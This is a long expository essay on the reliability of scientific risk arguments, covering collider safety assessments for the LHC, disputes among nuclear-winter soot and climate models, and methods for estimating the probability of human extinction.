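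The argument is sound only if its theory *T* is adequate, its model *M* applies that theory adequately, and its calculations *C* are correct. Ord and colleagues treat slips in calculation as independent of the other two, so

P(*A*) = P(*T*) P(*M* | *T*) P(*C*)

If the theory has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, and the model and the calculations each have a one in 1,000 chance, the argument has a 0.21 per cent chance of failing. Most of that chance comes from the model and the calculations, so trusting the theory is not enough to trust the argument.

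Dar and colleagues' argument needs about 30 steps. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. This is more than a million times their limit of two in a billion on the risk of disaster, but many errors would change that limit only by some factor. An error that made it 100 times too low would still leave the risk below two in 10 million. The most serious errors, such as overlooking short-lived strangelets, would remove the limit altogether.

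Ord and colleagues also calculated how low the risk must be for the LHC to be acceptable. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and 6.5 billion people are alive, P(*X*) must be below 1,000 / (6.5 × 10⁹), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If P(not *A*) is one in 10,000, P(*X* | not *A*) must then be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that CERN's report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

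According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at an Oxford conference. That could be a fair summary of what the physics implies if it is right. For the overall probability to be that low, the probability that the argument is wrong and a disaster happens, P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*), would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no human argument is that reliable.

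### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues took their evidence on errors from several fields. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggested that they would have retracted between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. One study found errors, mostly from rounding and copying, in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

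These figures show that careful people make mistakes even when lives are at stake, but they are a poor guide to the reliability of a collider study. A nurse may have minutes to work out a dose, whereas Giddings and Mangano spent nine months on their paper and consulted dozens of colleagues. Most rounding errors also don't change a paper's conclusion. But the retraction figures leave out every serious flaw that nobody has noticed.

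The collider studies' own record is more relevant. In a handful of papers, Dar and colleagues misstated what their limit meant, the first Brookhaven report called an alarming limit comfortable, and Tegmark and Bostrom at first applied their correction too widely. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect when RHIC had already been running for five years. If any serious mistake counts as a flaw, P(not *A*) was far above one in 10,000.

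But none of these mistakes revealed a new way for a collider to cause harm. A broad definition of a flaw makes P(not *A*) large, but it also makes P(*X* | not *A*) small, because most flaws of this kind have nothing to do with whether dangerous particles exist. Ord and colleagues' formula is correct, but anyone who uses it has to define *A* the same way throughout, and not combine the high error rate from a broad definition with the high chance of disaster from a narrow one.

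### Does the method forbid everything?

A critic could object that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that a falling pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a plausible way for it to do so, and that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for pencils, but for colliders much depends on what counts as plausible. Plaga's radiating black hole came with a detailed mechanism, but Giddings and Mangano calculated that it would give off almost no energy. A proposed mechanism deserves weight only after someone has competently checked it.

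Another objection is that uncertainty could just as well lower a risk as raise it, which is true when the reported risk is moderate. But a reported risk of one in a billion can hardly go lower, so almost any realistic doubt raises it. The online essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* explains why lotteries are different. The draw may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his probability of winning can remain tiny despite doubts about the model.

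The most serious difficulty is that there seems to be no basis for choosing a value for P(*X* | not *A*), and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should assess risks, replies to a similar complaint by arguing that experts often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. This argument justifies estimating P(*X* | not *A*) but doesn't provide a value.

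One way to make progress is to define *A* narrowly, as only Dar and colleagues' supernova argument. If that argument fails, a disaster still requires all four of Jaffe and colleagues' conditions. If each condition has a one in ten chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is one in 10,000, well below the 0.15 per cent that Ord and colleagues asked for. The individual numbers are invented, but physicists can discuss each condition, which is easier than guessing a single overall figure.

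Several independent arguments give more confidence than one because they are unlikely to all be wrong. If three arguments each have a one in 100 chance of failing independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a shared mistake that defeats all of them, the total is slightly over one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the shared mistake. Giddings and Mangano's first two arguments both depend on quantum effects near black holes. The third relies mainly on the behaviour of ordinary matter at larger distances, so it protects against a shared mistake better than another derivation of Hawking radiation would.

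The arguments also had authors and reviewers in common. Five people wrote CERN's safety report, four of whom worked at CERN. Mangano was one of the five, and the report took its analysis of black-hole growth from his paper with Giddings. This overlap makes a shared oversight more likely, though it does not make the physics wrong. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had recommended that someone play devil's advocate and search for flaws. Ord and colleagues similarly suggested that one team assess the risk and another try to show that it is real. They thought such checks could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

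They accept that their own paper could be wrong too. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a reported risk of one in a billion is the right figure to use, and a 10 per cent chance that the right figure is one in a million. The average is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million. Even someone who strongly doubts the paper's method should therefore estimate the risk at about 100 times the reported figure.

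Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and risk, doubted that he could make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. The essay *Advancing Certainty* quotes him and argues that people who try hard to be rational often fear overconfidence so much that they overcorrect. Yudkowsky's test has a weakness, because a person's record over a million assorted statements depends mostly on the weakest ones, and the case for the collider's safety has been checked far more than most.

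### Later work and the years of running

Research after 2008 raised a possibility that the earlier reports had not examined. The mass of the Higgs boson suggests that our vacuum may be unstable, though it should last an extremely long time. *Higgs Vacuum Decay from Particle Collisions?* (Cuspinera, Gregory and colleagues, 2018) examines whether a tiny black hole could trigger the decay, much as a speck of dust can start a bubble in a liquid. It concludes that black holes made in a collider could not, but that those made by cosmic rays might. This partly supports Ord and colleagues, because researchers identified a possible new way to cause a disaster after the experts had reported, although it did not make the LHC dangerous.

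Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, disagrees and thinks black holes would hardly speed up the decay. He calculated that starting a bubble takes about 1,000 Higgs bosons packed together, with a total energy of about 500 joules if the instability begins at 10¹⁰ GeV, the value that current measurements favour. An LHC collision has about 2 × 10⁻⁶ joules. Even with enough energy, a collision of a few particles would almost never produce so many Higgs bosons in the right arrangement. Strumia adds that cosmic rays probably collide far more often near the objects that accelerate them than was previously estimated for open space, which would make the natural experiment much larger.

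The LHC has run for well over a decade without harming the Earth, but this adds only limited evidence that it is safe. Its planned collisions would increase the number the Earth has already experienced at that energy by less than one part in 100,000. They do provide some new evidence, because their products can be slow. But survivors would see a safe record even if the collisions were dangerous, and some of the black holes that Giddings and Mangano considered would take tens of thousands of years to do visible damage.

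Even without those problems, a safe record is weak evidence that an equally long future will be safe. If disasters happened on average once in a period that long, the Earth, like the Moon, would still have had a fair chance of surviving so far, and the next such period would be just as dangerous.

Measurements from the colliders are more useful evidence of safety than the fact that nothing went wrong. Ellis and colleagues used RHIC data to show that the particles produced there fit a simple model based on temperature and the density of protons and neutrons. That density falls at higher energies, so strangelets should be even harder to make at the LHC than at RHIC. This strengthened the safety argument in the case where Dar and colleagues had admitted their margin was weak. Observation selection does not undermine this evidence, because people would have survived to measure a harmless strangelet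 or a different pattern of particles.

The LHC has also found no microscopic black holes. If it were making black holes that evaporate, its detectors should have recorded bursts of many particles. The absence of these bursts makes it less likely that the LHC can produce black holes at all, but it is weaker evidence against stable ones, which would escape without a burst and show up only as missing energy.

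A collider more powerful than the LHC would need a new assessment, because it could make heavier particles. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) began one for a proposed 100 TeV collider, which would have about seven times the LHC's energy. They recalculated how many black holes the Earth would capture and how similar black holes would affect white dwarfs and neutron stars, and they ruled out the production of stable, electrically charged black holes.

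## Nuclear winter and models tested only in parts

Nuclear winter is a proposed global cooling caused by soot from cities burning in a nuclear war. Collider physicists could point to the many similar collisions that cosmic rays had already produced, but no natural process has burned a hundred modern cities within a few days. Researchers therefore combine models of weapons, fires, smoke and climate. They can compare some of these models with wildfires, volcanic eruptions and the bombed cities of the Second World War, but only a nuclear war would test all of them together, as Sagan remarked in 1983.

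### From bombs to failed harvests

The chain starts with the number of weapons and their targets. Heat and blast from each explosion start fires over some area. How much burns there depends on the fuel load, the mass of wood, plastic, furniture and other combustible material per square metre. Some of the burnt fuel becomes soot, tiny particles of black carbon that absorb sunlight.

Rain usually clears soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can last for years because it is above the rain. The stratosphere begins about 11 kilometres up over Hamburg and 16 to 19 kilometres up over India. Soot there shades the ground and heats the surrounding air, which makes the soot rise further. The surface cools, less rain falls, growing seasons shorten and harvests fail.

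The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, estimates the smoke from such fires with a formula that Seiler and Crutzen devised in 1980 for burning vegetation. With one more factor for the rise of the smoke, the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere is

*M* = *A* × *F* × *C* × *E* × *L*

where *A* is the burned area, *F* the fuel load, *C* the fraction of the fuel that burns, *E* the mass of soot per kilogram of burnt fuel, and *L* the share of the soot that gets high enough.

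In the scenario that researchers have studied most, India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over cities. If each bomb burns 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, *A* is 1,300 square kilometres. Suppose that each square metre holds 300 kilograms of fuel, that all of it burns, that 1.6 per cent of it becomes soot, and that rain removes a fifth of the soot on the way up. Then

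*M* = 1.3 × 10⁹ × 300 × 1 × 0.016 × 0.8 ≈ 5 × 10⁹ kilograms

This is 5 million tonnes, the amount that the best-known studies of this war place just below the stratosphere.

### How errors multiply

An error in any factor changes the result in the same proportion. If each of the five factors could be as much as twice or as little as half its central value, the result could be anywhere from 1/32 to 32 (2⁵) times the central estimate. For a central estimate of 5 million tonnes of soot, the range is about 160,000 tonnes to 160 million tonnes. The upper end is more soot than most studies assume for an all-out war between the United States and Russia.

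The five errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the typical error in a sum of five independent terms is √5 times the error in one. The typical error in *M* is therefore a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. A published estimate has a similar spread. In 1990 Richard Turco and colleagues estimated that a full-scale war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would produce 20 to 290 million tonnes of soot, a range that extends a factor of 3.8 either side of 76 million.

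But the errors may not be independent. A heavier fuel load makes a hotter fire, which lifts its smoke higher, so overestimating *F* tends to mean overestimating *L* too. If those two errors always matched, the typical error would grow to a factor of 2^√7, or 6.3. More fuel can also use up the available oxygen, so that a smaller fraction burns. If the errors in *F* and *C* always cancelled, the typical error would shrink to a factor of 2^√3, or 3.3.

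The next step, from soot to sunlight, can also reduce the effect of an error. The share of direct sunlight that passes through a smoke layer is roughly *e*^(−*d*), where the optical depth *d* is proportional to the soot overhead. Halving *d* from 4 to 2 reduces the blocked share only from 98 to 86 per cent, whereas halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces it from 18 to 10 per cent. A prediction of darkness after a very large war can therefore hold despite errors in the soot estimate that would nearly halve the predicted dimming after a small one.

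### The 1983 forecast and the Kuwait oil fires

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks proposed that smoke from a nuclear war would severely affect the atmosphere (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008, *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*). Turco, Toon, Sagan and two colleagues extended the idea in *Science* in 1983 by calculating how far the land would cool. For several wars of thousands of megatons, they found that only a few per cent of normal sunlight would reach the ground and that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C. They also found that 100 megatons would cause months of frost if the bombs fell on city centres.

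Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds carrying warmth from the sea. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included heat from the oceans and found much less cooling. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that the large studies of the 1980s weakened the most extreme predictions but supported the view that a superpower war would cause catastrophic global cooling.

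An unplanned test of part of the theory came in 1991. In January, as war over Kuwait began, Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through the smoke that spring and reported that it absorbed 75 to 80 per cent of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf. But the fires produced fewer particles than expected, and the smoke was less black, stayed low and soon cleared. It did not damage South Asia's harvests, and Sagan acknowledged his mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

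The Kuwait fires mainly tested *L*, the share of soot that rises high enough, and to some extent *E*, the soot made from each kilogram of fuel. Sagan had overestimated both. The fires showed that dark smoke released near the ground will not necessarily climb to the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight. They were a poor test of a burning city, because the wells were separate jets of flame scattered across a desert, whereas a city fire can merge into a single column. They also made only about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, or 0.1 million tonnes a month. But anyone who attributes the failed prediction to weak fires has to say how strong a fire must be, and that question is central to the present dispute.

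### Regional wars and the Los Alamos simulation

Toon, Turco, Alan Robock and others returned to the subject in 2007, using modern climate models to simulate a much smaller war. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* found that 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on subtropical cities, with less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive power of the world's arsenal, would cool the Earth for years. In 2014 Michael Mills and colleagues repeated the scenario with a model that also included atmospheric chemistry, the oceans and sea ice. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, they calculated that the soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to 1/*e*, or 37 per cent, of its starting amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier models.

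In *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, Hess (2020) describes the effects of such a conflict in Mills's simulation. The Earth's surface would be colder than at any time in the past 1,000 years, and killing frosts would shorten growing seasons by up to 40 days. Heating of the upper atmosphere would destroy 20 to 50 per cent of the ozone over populated areas, exposing people and crops to more ultraviolet light.

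Mills and colleagues put 5 million tonnes of soot into their climate model, between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up, without simulating the fires that would produce it. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos tried to calculate the amount and height of the soot by simulating the fireball and the fire. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* reported that the same 100 bombs would make about 3.7 million tonnes of soot but that nearly all of it would stay below 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. Any significant effect on global temperature would end within five years, and no simulation produced a nuclear winter.

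The two groups' soot totals look close, but they reached them in opposite ways. Mills's total comes from a lot of fuel and a low soot yield. Reisner's group had little fuel but assumed that all the carbon that burned became soot, which by their own estimate is 10 to 100 times too much. When they ran the climate model with Mills's soot at the height Mills used, they got cooling similar to Mills's, so the disagreement was almost entirely about the fires.

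Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the fire simulated at Los Alamos was too weak. Some cities bombed in the Second World War had firestorms, in which many fires merge into a single rising column that sucks in air from all sides. Under a standard rule, a firestorm requires at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, light winds, and fire in half the buildings of an area larger than 1.3 square kilometres. Reisner's group had modelled a suburb of Atlanta. Robock and colleagues calculated that it held only 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre in the area that a Hiroshima-size bomb would burn, and 9.1 over the whole simulated area. They also objected that the simulated fire lasted 40 minutes, whereas the fires of Hiroshima and Hamburg lasted many hours.

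Reisner's group ran the model again with more fuel. Raising the load from 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre only doubled the soot, and a load of 720 raised it about sixfold. In the simulations, the fire ran short of oxygen, so *C* fell as *F* rose. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, they conceded that their model had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely anyway in Indian and Pakistani cities because concrete buildings would collapse into rubble and smother the flames. They defended the short simulation by arguing that paper and other light fuels burn first and produce most of the soot that can reach high altitudes.

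They called their conversion of all burnt fuel to soot an upper bound. It is an upper bound for *E*, but the case for a small effect also depends on *L*, and they had not used the worst credible value for *L*.

The main reason to doubt their value of *L* is that they simulated dry air. When moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat. Condensing 10 grams of water in each kilogram of air warms it by about 25°C, which can drive a plume much higher. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps showed in 2022 that firestorm plumes need this heat to reach the stratosphere, and they concluded that researchers should not use dry simulations to study smoke height. Reisner's group had already agreed that the question needed more research, and pointed out that condensation also makes rain, which might wash out more than the 20 per cent of soot that Mills had assumed. Leaving out moisture is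 a serious gap in the Los Alamos result, but it does not show that Mills's figure is correct.

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), a study from the Livermore weapons laboratory, simulated individual fire plumes with more than one fuel load and passed the soot to a climate model. When 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre, rain soon removed the soot. When 160 kilograms burned, enough soot reached the stratosphere to disturb the climate for about four years, roughly half as long as in Mills's simulation. This is the most informative of the regional studies because it shows that measuring fuel load would do most to settle the dispute.

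That measurement is uncertain. Toon's group estimated fuel from population, starting from 11 tonnes per person and halving it for developing countries. The National Academies cite a study of Washington, DC, that found 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes per person, depending on the district. They also cite a survey that put whole American cities at 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre of ground, well below the firestorm threshold. In Kanpur, India, a survey of homes found an average of 30 kilograms per square metre of floor. At that rate, reaching 300 kilograms per square metre of ground would take the equivalent of ten storeys of housing on every plot and street. Shops, factories and vehicles add fuel that the Kanpur survey left out, and city centres are denser than whole cities. Even so, these surveys suggest that 300 is a high figure, while an Atlanta suburb gives a low one.

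### What Hiroshima and wildfires can confirm

The 15-kiloton bomb dropped on Hiroshima started a firestorm in a city built largely of wood. Nagasaki had no firestorm, probably because of its hills. Two cities are too few to give a reliable rate of firestorms, and neither resembled a modern city of concrete towers. No one measured how much soot rose from Hiroshima or how high it went, so the bombing provides evidence about *A* and the type of fire but hardly any about *L*.

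The bombed cities could still provide a useful test of the fire models. Hess reports that Reisner's later simulations also failed to produce a firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago, even with a 100-kiloton bomb. Either modern American cities do not burn that way or the model cannot produce firestorms at all, in which case its results are not evidence about either city. Simulating Hamburg would help to distinguish the two explanations, because bombers did start a firestorm there and researchers have estimated the city's fuel at 120 to 470 kilograms per square metre.

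Wildfires provide evidence about how soot behaves in the stratosphere. In 2017, fires in British Columbia created storm clouds that carried smoke to about 12 kilometres. Pengfei Yu, Toon, Robock and others reported in 2019 that sunlight heated the soot and lifted the plume to 23 kilometres within two months. Robock said in Eco-Business's *'Small' nuclear war could bring global cooling* that researchers had earlier modelled this self-lofting as a consequence of nuclear war. The prediction passed a real test, since the plume could have stayed where it was. But the smoke disappeared sooner than a standard model predicted, because reactions with ozone destroyed much of its organic material.

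The fires also produced far less soot than a nuclear war might. Australian wildfires in 2019 put 0.9 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, according to Cheung, Kushner and colleagues in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, a preprint from December 2025. Only 2.5 per cent of that, about 22,000 tonnes, was soot. The regional-war studies assume more than 200 times as much. Using wildfires to predict a nuclear winter is less of a leap than assuming a rigid Earth, as Kelvin did, but the smoke may still behave differently, because soot particles clump together faster in a denser cloud.

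Volcanic eruptions provide evidence about the cooling. Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius after it erupted in 1991. Volcanic droplets in the stratosphere mostly reflect sunlight, whereas soot absorbs it, so eruptions are a better test of how the surface responds to reduced sunlight than of how long soot would stay in the air.

### Why models of nature cannot be verified

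Each of these comparisons tests one link under conditions unlike those of a nuclear war. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that even much better tests could never verify a model of a natural system, meaning show it to be true. Mathematicians can verify a statement in a closed system, where they have laid down every assumption. Natural systems are open, so a model of one always needs inputs that nobody knows completely, such as the fuel in every street, and it uses rough averages for processes too small to calculate.

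A successful prediction does not show that a model is correct, since a different model could have made the same prediction. Two errors in one model can also cancel out. A smoke model that produces twice as much soot as a real fire, but lifts only half the correct share of it into the stratosphere, will put the right amount there. It may still be wrong if the fuel or the weather changes. Oreskes and her co-authors concluded that observations can confirm a model only partly, and that models are most useful for exploring what might happen and for challenging accepted ideas.

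It is fair to object that no scientific theory meets this standard. Duhem had made much the same point about physics, and engineers still trust models when they design bridges, so the lack of proof alone is no reason to dismiss a forecast. But bridge designers can compare thousands of predictions with bridges that stood or fell, and weather forecasters can check their models every day. Nuclear-winter modellers have no such record for the complete chain. The argument therefore weakens a precise claim, such as a soot lifetime of 8.7 years, more than the general claim that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the ground.

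### The National Academies report and agreement between models

The 2025 National Academies report reviewed each link except radioactive fallout, which was outside its remit, and ran no new models. It judged the climate science "relatively robust" but found that much less is known about how countries would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. It also found that researchers have done too little modelling, have not organised it well enough and have not tested their models comprehensively (Finding 8-1).

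The National Academies also state that uncertainty "accumulates over the entire assessment pathway". This is generally right, although cancelling errors and thick smoke can make particular links in the pathway less sensitive than the statement suggests. The choice of war scenario alone can matter more than many of the physical uncertainties. In the National Academies' regional scenario, countries use 150 warheads but aim only 20 at or near urban areas, because most military targets are elsewhere. In the India-Pakistan studies, all 100 bombs hit cities, causing five times as many urban fires. The committee assigned no probability to any scenario.

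To reduce the uncertainty, Recommendation 8-1 in the National Academies' conclusion calls on US agencies to organise model intercomparison projects, in which several groups give different models the same inputs and compare the results. The committee suggests working one stage at a time. Fire modellers would pass a low and a high estimate of soot to climate modellers, who would pass a range of cooling estimates to crop modellers. If climate models given the same soot estimate then produced different results, the difference could not come from the fire models.

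As with the safety arguments for colliders, agreement between models is good evidence only if the models are unlikely to share a mistake. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2011 that climate scientists usually cannot show that their models are independent enough for agreement to justify much extra confidence.

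Some agreement between nuclear winter studies passes this test better than the rest. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) compares a simulation of 150 million tonnes of soot in one climate model with an older experiment using another. The average surface temperature fell by more than 8°C in both. The Los Alamos group's reproduction of the cooling Mills found is weaker evidence, because both groups used the same climate model.

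In 2026 a British group used a third model to simulate a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. The University of Exeter's announcement, *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, reports that the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of about 5°C in Russia, and that the effects lasted about six years. This result supports the claim that soot in the stratosphere cools the surface. It doesn't support any estimate of the amount of soot, because *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, the paper behind the announcement, assumed 5 million tonnes.

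Studies have also reused the same starting height for the soot. Mills placed it between the pressure levels of 300 and 150 hectopascals. Cheung's group in Canada used the same layer, as did Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026) in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*. A common input makes climate models easier to compare. But if real fires leave most of their soot lower down, as the Los Alamos group found, every study that starts from this layer will overestimate the cooling, however well the models agree.

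### A disagreement about the climate

Cheung and colleagues found that even the climate link can produce unexpected results. They used a Canadian climate model to simulate the release of between 12 and 24 million tonnes of soot over the United States and Russia in January. With 12 million tonnes, the Earth's surface was 0.39°C colder than normal in the first two months but 0.36°C warmer in the first northern summer. It then cooled again and stayed about 0.17°C below normal in years 6 to 15. With 24 million tonnes, the surface no longer warmed on average that summer, and the later cooling was 0.62°C, more than three times as much as with half the soot. A denser soot cloud heats up more, so a larger share of it rises too high for rain to remove.

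Robock reviewed *Unexpected land-surface warming* for the journal, which published his comments beside it in December 2025. He asked for major revisions because the paper did not explain the summer warming. He also asked why the soot disappeared so quickly, and why a paper that called for model comparisons had not used the amounts of soot in earlier studies. An anonymous referee added in February 2026 that most of the results came from only three runs each, too few to separate a small effect from ordinary variation between years. The referee also pointed out that the loss of sunlight was at least twice as large as the extra infrared heat that was supposed to explain the warming.

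Cheung answered in April 2026 with new analysis. The warming occurred mainly in dry regions with few clouds, such as Tibet and northern Africa, where the heated air held more water vapour and sent more infrared radiation down to the ground. The soot that reached the stratosphere lasted three to four years, within the two-to-eight-year range of earlier work. The authors had chosen about 20 million tonnes because it was Turco's lower limit for a full-scale war.

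The reply makes the warming more plausible, but only another model can show whether it is peculiar to this one, which represents the stratosphere coarsely and becomes unstable above about 40 million tonnes of soot. The difference in soot lifetime matters more. With Mills's lifetime of 8.7 years, 32 per cent of the soot in the stratosphere would remain after ten years, compared with only 6 per cent if the lifetime were 3.5 years. The Canadian model also lost more than two-thirds of all the soot in the first year, whereas earlier studies lost less than a third. The climate link is more reliable than the fire link, but the models agree much more on whether the Earth would cool than on how long the cooling would last.

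### Weapons laboratories and universities

Ross, a historian, observes that the two sides mostly work for different kinds of institutions. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have usually predicted severe cooling, and researchers at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have usually doubted it. In the 1980s the leading doubter was Edward Teller, who had once asked whether a bomb could ignite the air. He said that the uncertainties were too large and called Sagan a "propagandizer", but he did not directly deny that a nuclear war might cool the Earth.

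Ross takes the universities' side. He argues that the weapons laboratories gain from a policy that keeps open the option of striking first, and that nuclear winter undermines this policy because the attacker's own harvests would fail. He also complains that the laboratories present themselves as the objective party and do not work with civilian researchers. These are reasons to examine the Los Alamos result closely, but they do not show that it is wrong. Ross agrees that criticism of the civilian studies can be legitimate.

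The same reasoning applies to the other side. Sagan and his colleagues openly hoped that their findings would change nuclear policy, and a researcher who wants disarmament has a motive to choose assumptions that lead to higher estimates of soot. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, paid for the Canadian study. That study nevertheless reported a brief warming and a shorter life for the soot, and neither result makes nuclear war look worse.

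Bias weakens evidence without reversing it. Suppose a neutral group would report a small effect with probability 0.8 if the effect is small and 0.2 if it is large. Its report multiplies the odds of a small effect by 4. A group inclined to find small effects might report one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so its report would multiply the odds by only 1.5. By the same logic, results that go against a group's interests deserve extra weight. Examples are Livermore's finding that heavy fuel loads would disturb the climate for years, and the estimate by Thompson and Schneider, who worked at a civilian research centre, of less cooling than was predicted in 1983.

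An institution can also affect a result even when nobody wants a particular answer. According to Hess, Reisner's group modelled Atlanta partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to name a foreign city as a target. The choice gave them good data on buildings, but a fuel load far below the other group's estimate for any of the Indian and Pakistani targets. Anyone can check an input like this and rerun the model with a different one, which is more useful than guessing at motives.

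A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the physical and social effects of nuclear war, the first UN study of the subject since 1988. Ross notes that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for it, and that the United States abstained. An international panel would depend less on either American camp, but it would still need measurements of how much fuel modern cities hold and how they burn.

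## Estimates of the chance of human extinction

Researchers on nuclear winter can calculate how soot would dim the Sun, though they disagree about the amount of soot. Nobody has a comparable theory of how humans might go extinct. Researchers still publish probabilities of extinction, and people use them to decide which dangers deserve money and attention. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 such claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Many concern "existential risk", a wider category that usually includes the collapse of civilisation.

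Beard and his co-authors judged each method by its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its usefulness to decision-makers and how easily a small research group could apply it. They found no method that was clearly best overall, and the best methods were the hardest to use. About 45 per cent of the sources relied at least partly on someone's opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

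### Extending the historical record

The simplest method is to count how often something has happened. Geologists can do this for very large eruptions and asteroid impacts, but for extinction itself the record is just a long run of years without one. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant chance *μ* of ending the species each year, the chance of lasting that long would be

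*e*^(−200,000*μ*)

If the natural risk of human extinction were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of humanity surviving its first 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used such reasoning in 2019 to argue that the natural risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year, or 0.7 per cent a century. Observation selection complicates the argument, since only a surviving species can make it. The argument also does not cover the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which did not exist for most of those 200,000 years.

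Short records easily miss rare events. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid impact with a yearly chance of 0.004. There is a 67 per cent chance that a century will pass without one, and after such a century an analyst who counted only impacts would put the risk at zero. Gordon Woo, who studies catastrophe risk, recommends counting near misses as well. This works well for asteroids, because astronomers can measure how close an asteroid came, but it is harder for nuclear crises, because historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

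When the feared event is larger than any on record, researchers often use a toy model, a simple formula for estimating the chance of large events from that of small ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, while Bagus assumed that deaths from influenza pandemics follow an exponential curve. The choice of curve can matter more than the data. Suppose that one outbreak in ten kills more than 1 million people and one in 100 kills more than 2 million. An exponential curve through these points divides the chance by ten for every further million deaths, so only one outbreak in 10 billion would kill more than 10 million. A power law through the same points divides the chance by ten each time the number of deaths doubles, so one outbreak in 21,000 would kill that many.

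Some philosophers have tried to estimate the chance of extinction without a record of past disasters. In Richard Gott's version of the doomsday argument, we have no reason to think we live at a special point in human history, so there is a 2.5 per cent chance that we live in its last 2.5 per cent. In that case the past 200,000 years are at least 39 times as long as the time remaining, and humanity has less than about 5,100 years left. Another version of the argument gives a 20 per cent chance of extinction within a century. Beard and colleagues rate these arguments very low on everything except ease of use, but accept that they can supply a starting credence. With so little evidence to update on, the starting credence largely determines the final estimate.

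### Multiplying the steps

A staged argument estimates the chance of an unprecedented disaster by breaking it into steps that are easier to judge and multiplying their probabilities. Martin Hellman used four steps to estimate the chance of nuclear war, starting with events that could lead to something like the Cuban missile crisis. He acknowledged selecting his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

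As with the soot estimates, multiplication turns small differences into large ones. If an estimate multiplies the probabilities of six steps, the result is 1.6 per cent when each step is given 0.5 and 26 per cent when each is given 0.8. Two people might disagree only mildly about each step, with no data to decide between them, and end up a factor of 17 apart.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance that experiments on dangerous influenza viruses would start a pandemic. In their two-step model, someone in the laboratory catches the virus, and then the safeguards against its spread fail. The virologist Ron Fouchier used the same model, but according to Beard and colleagues, his result differed from theirs by a factor of more than 10 million.

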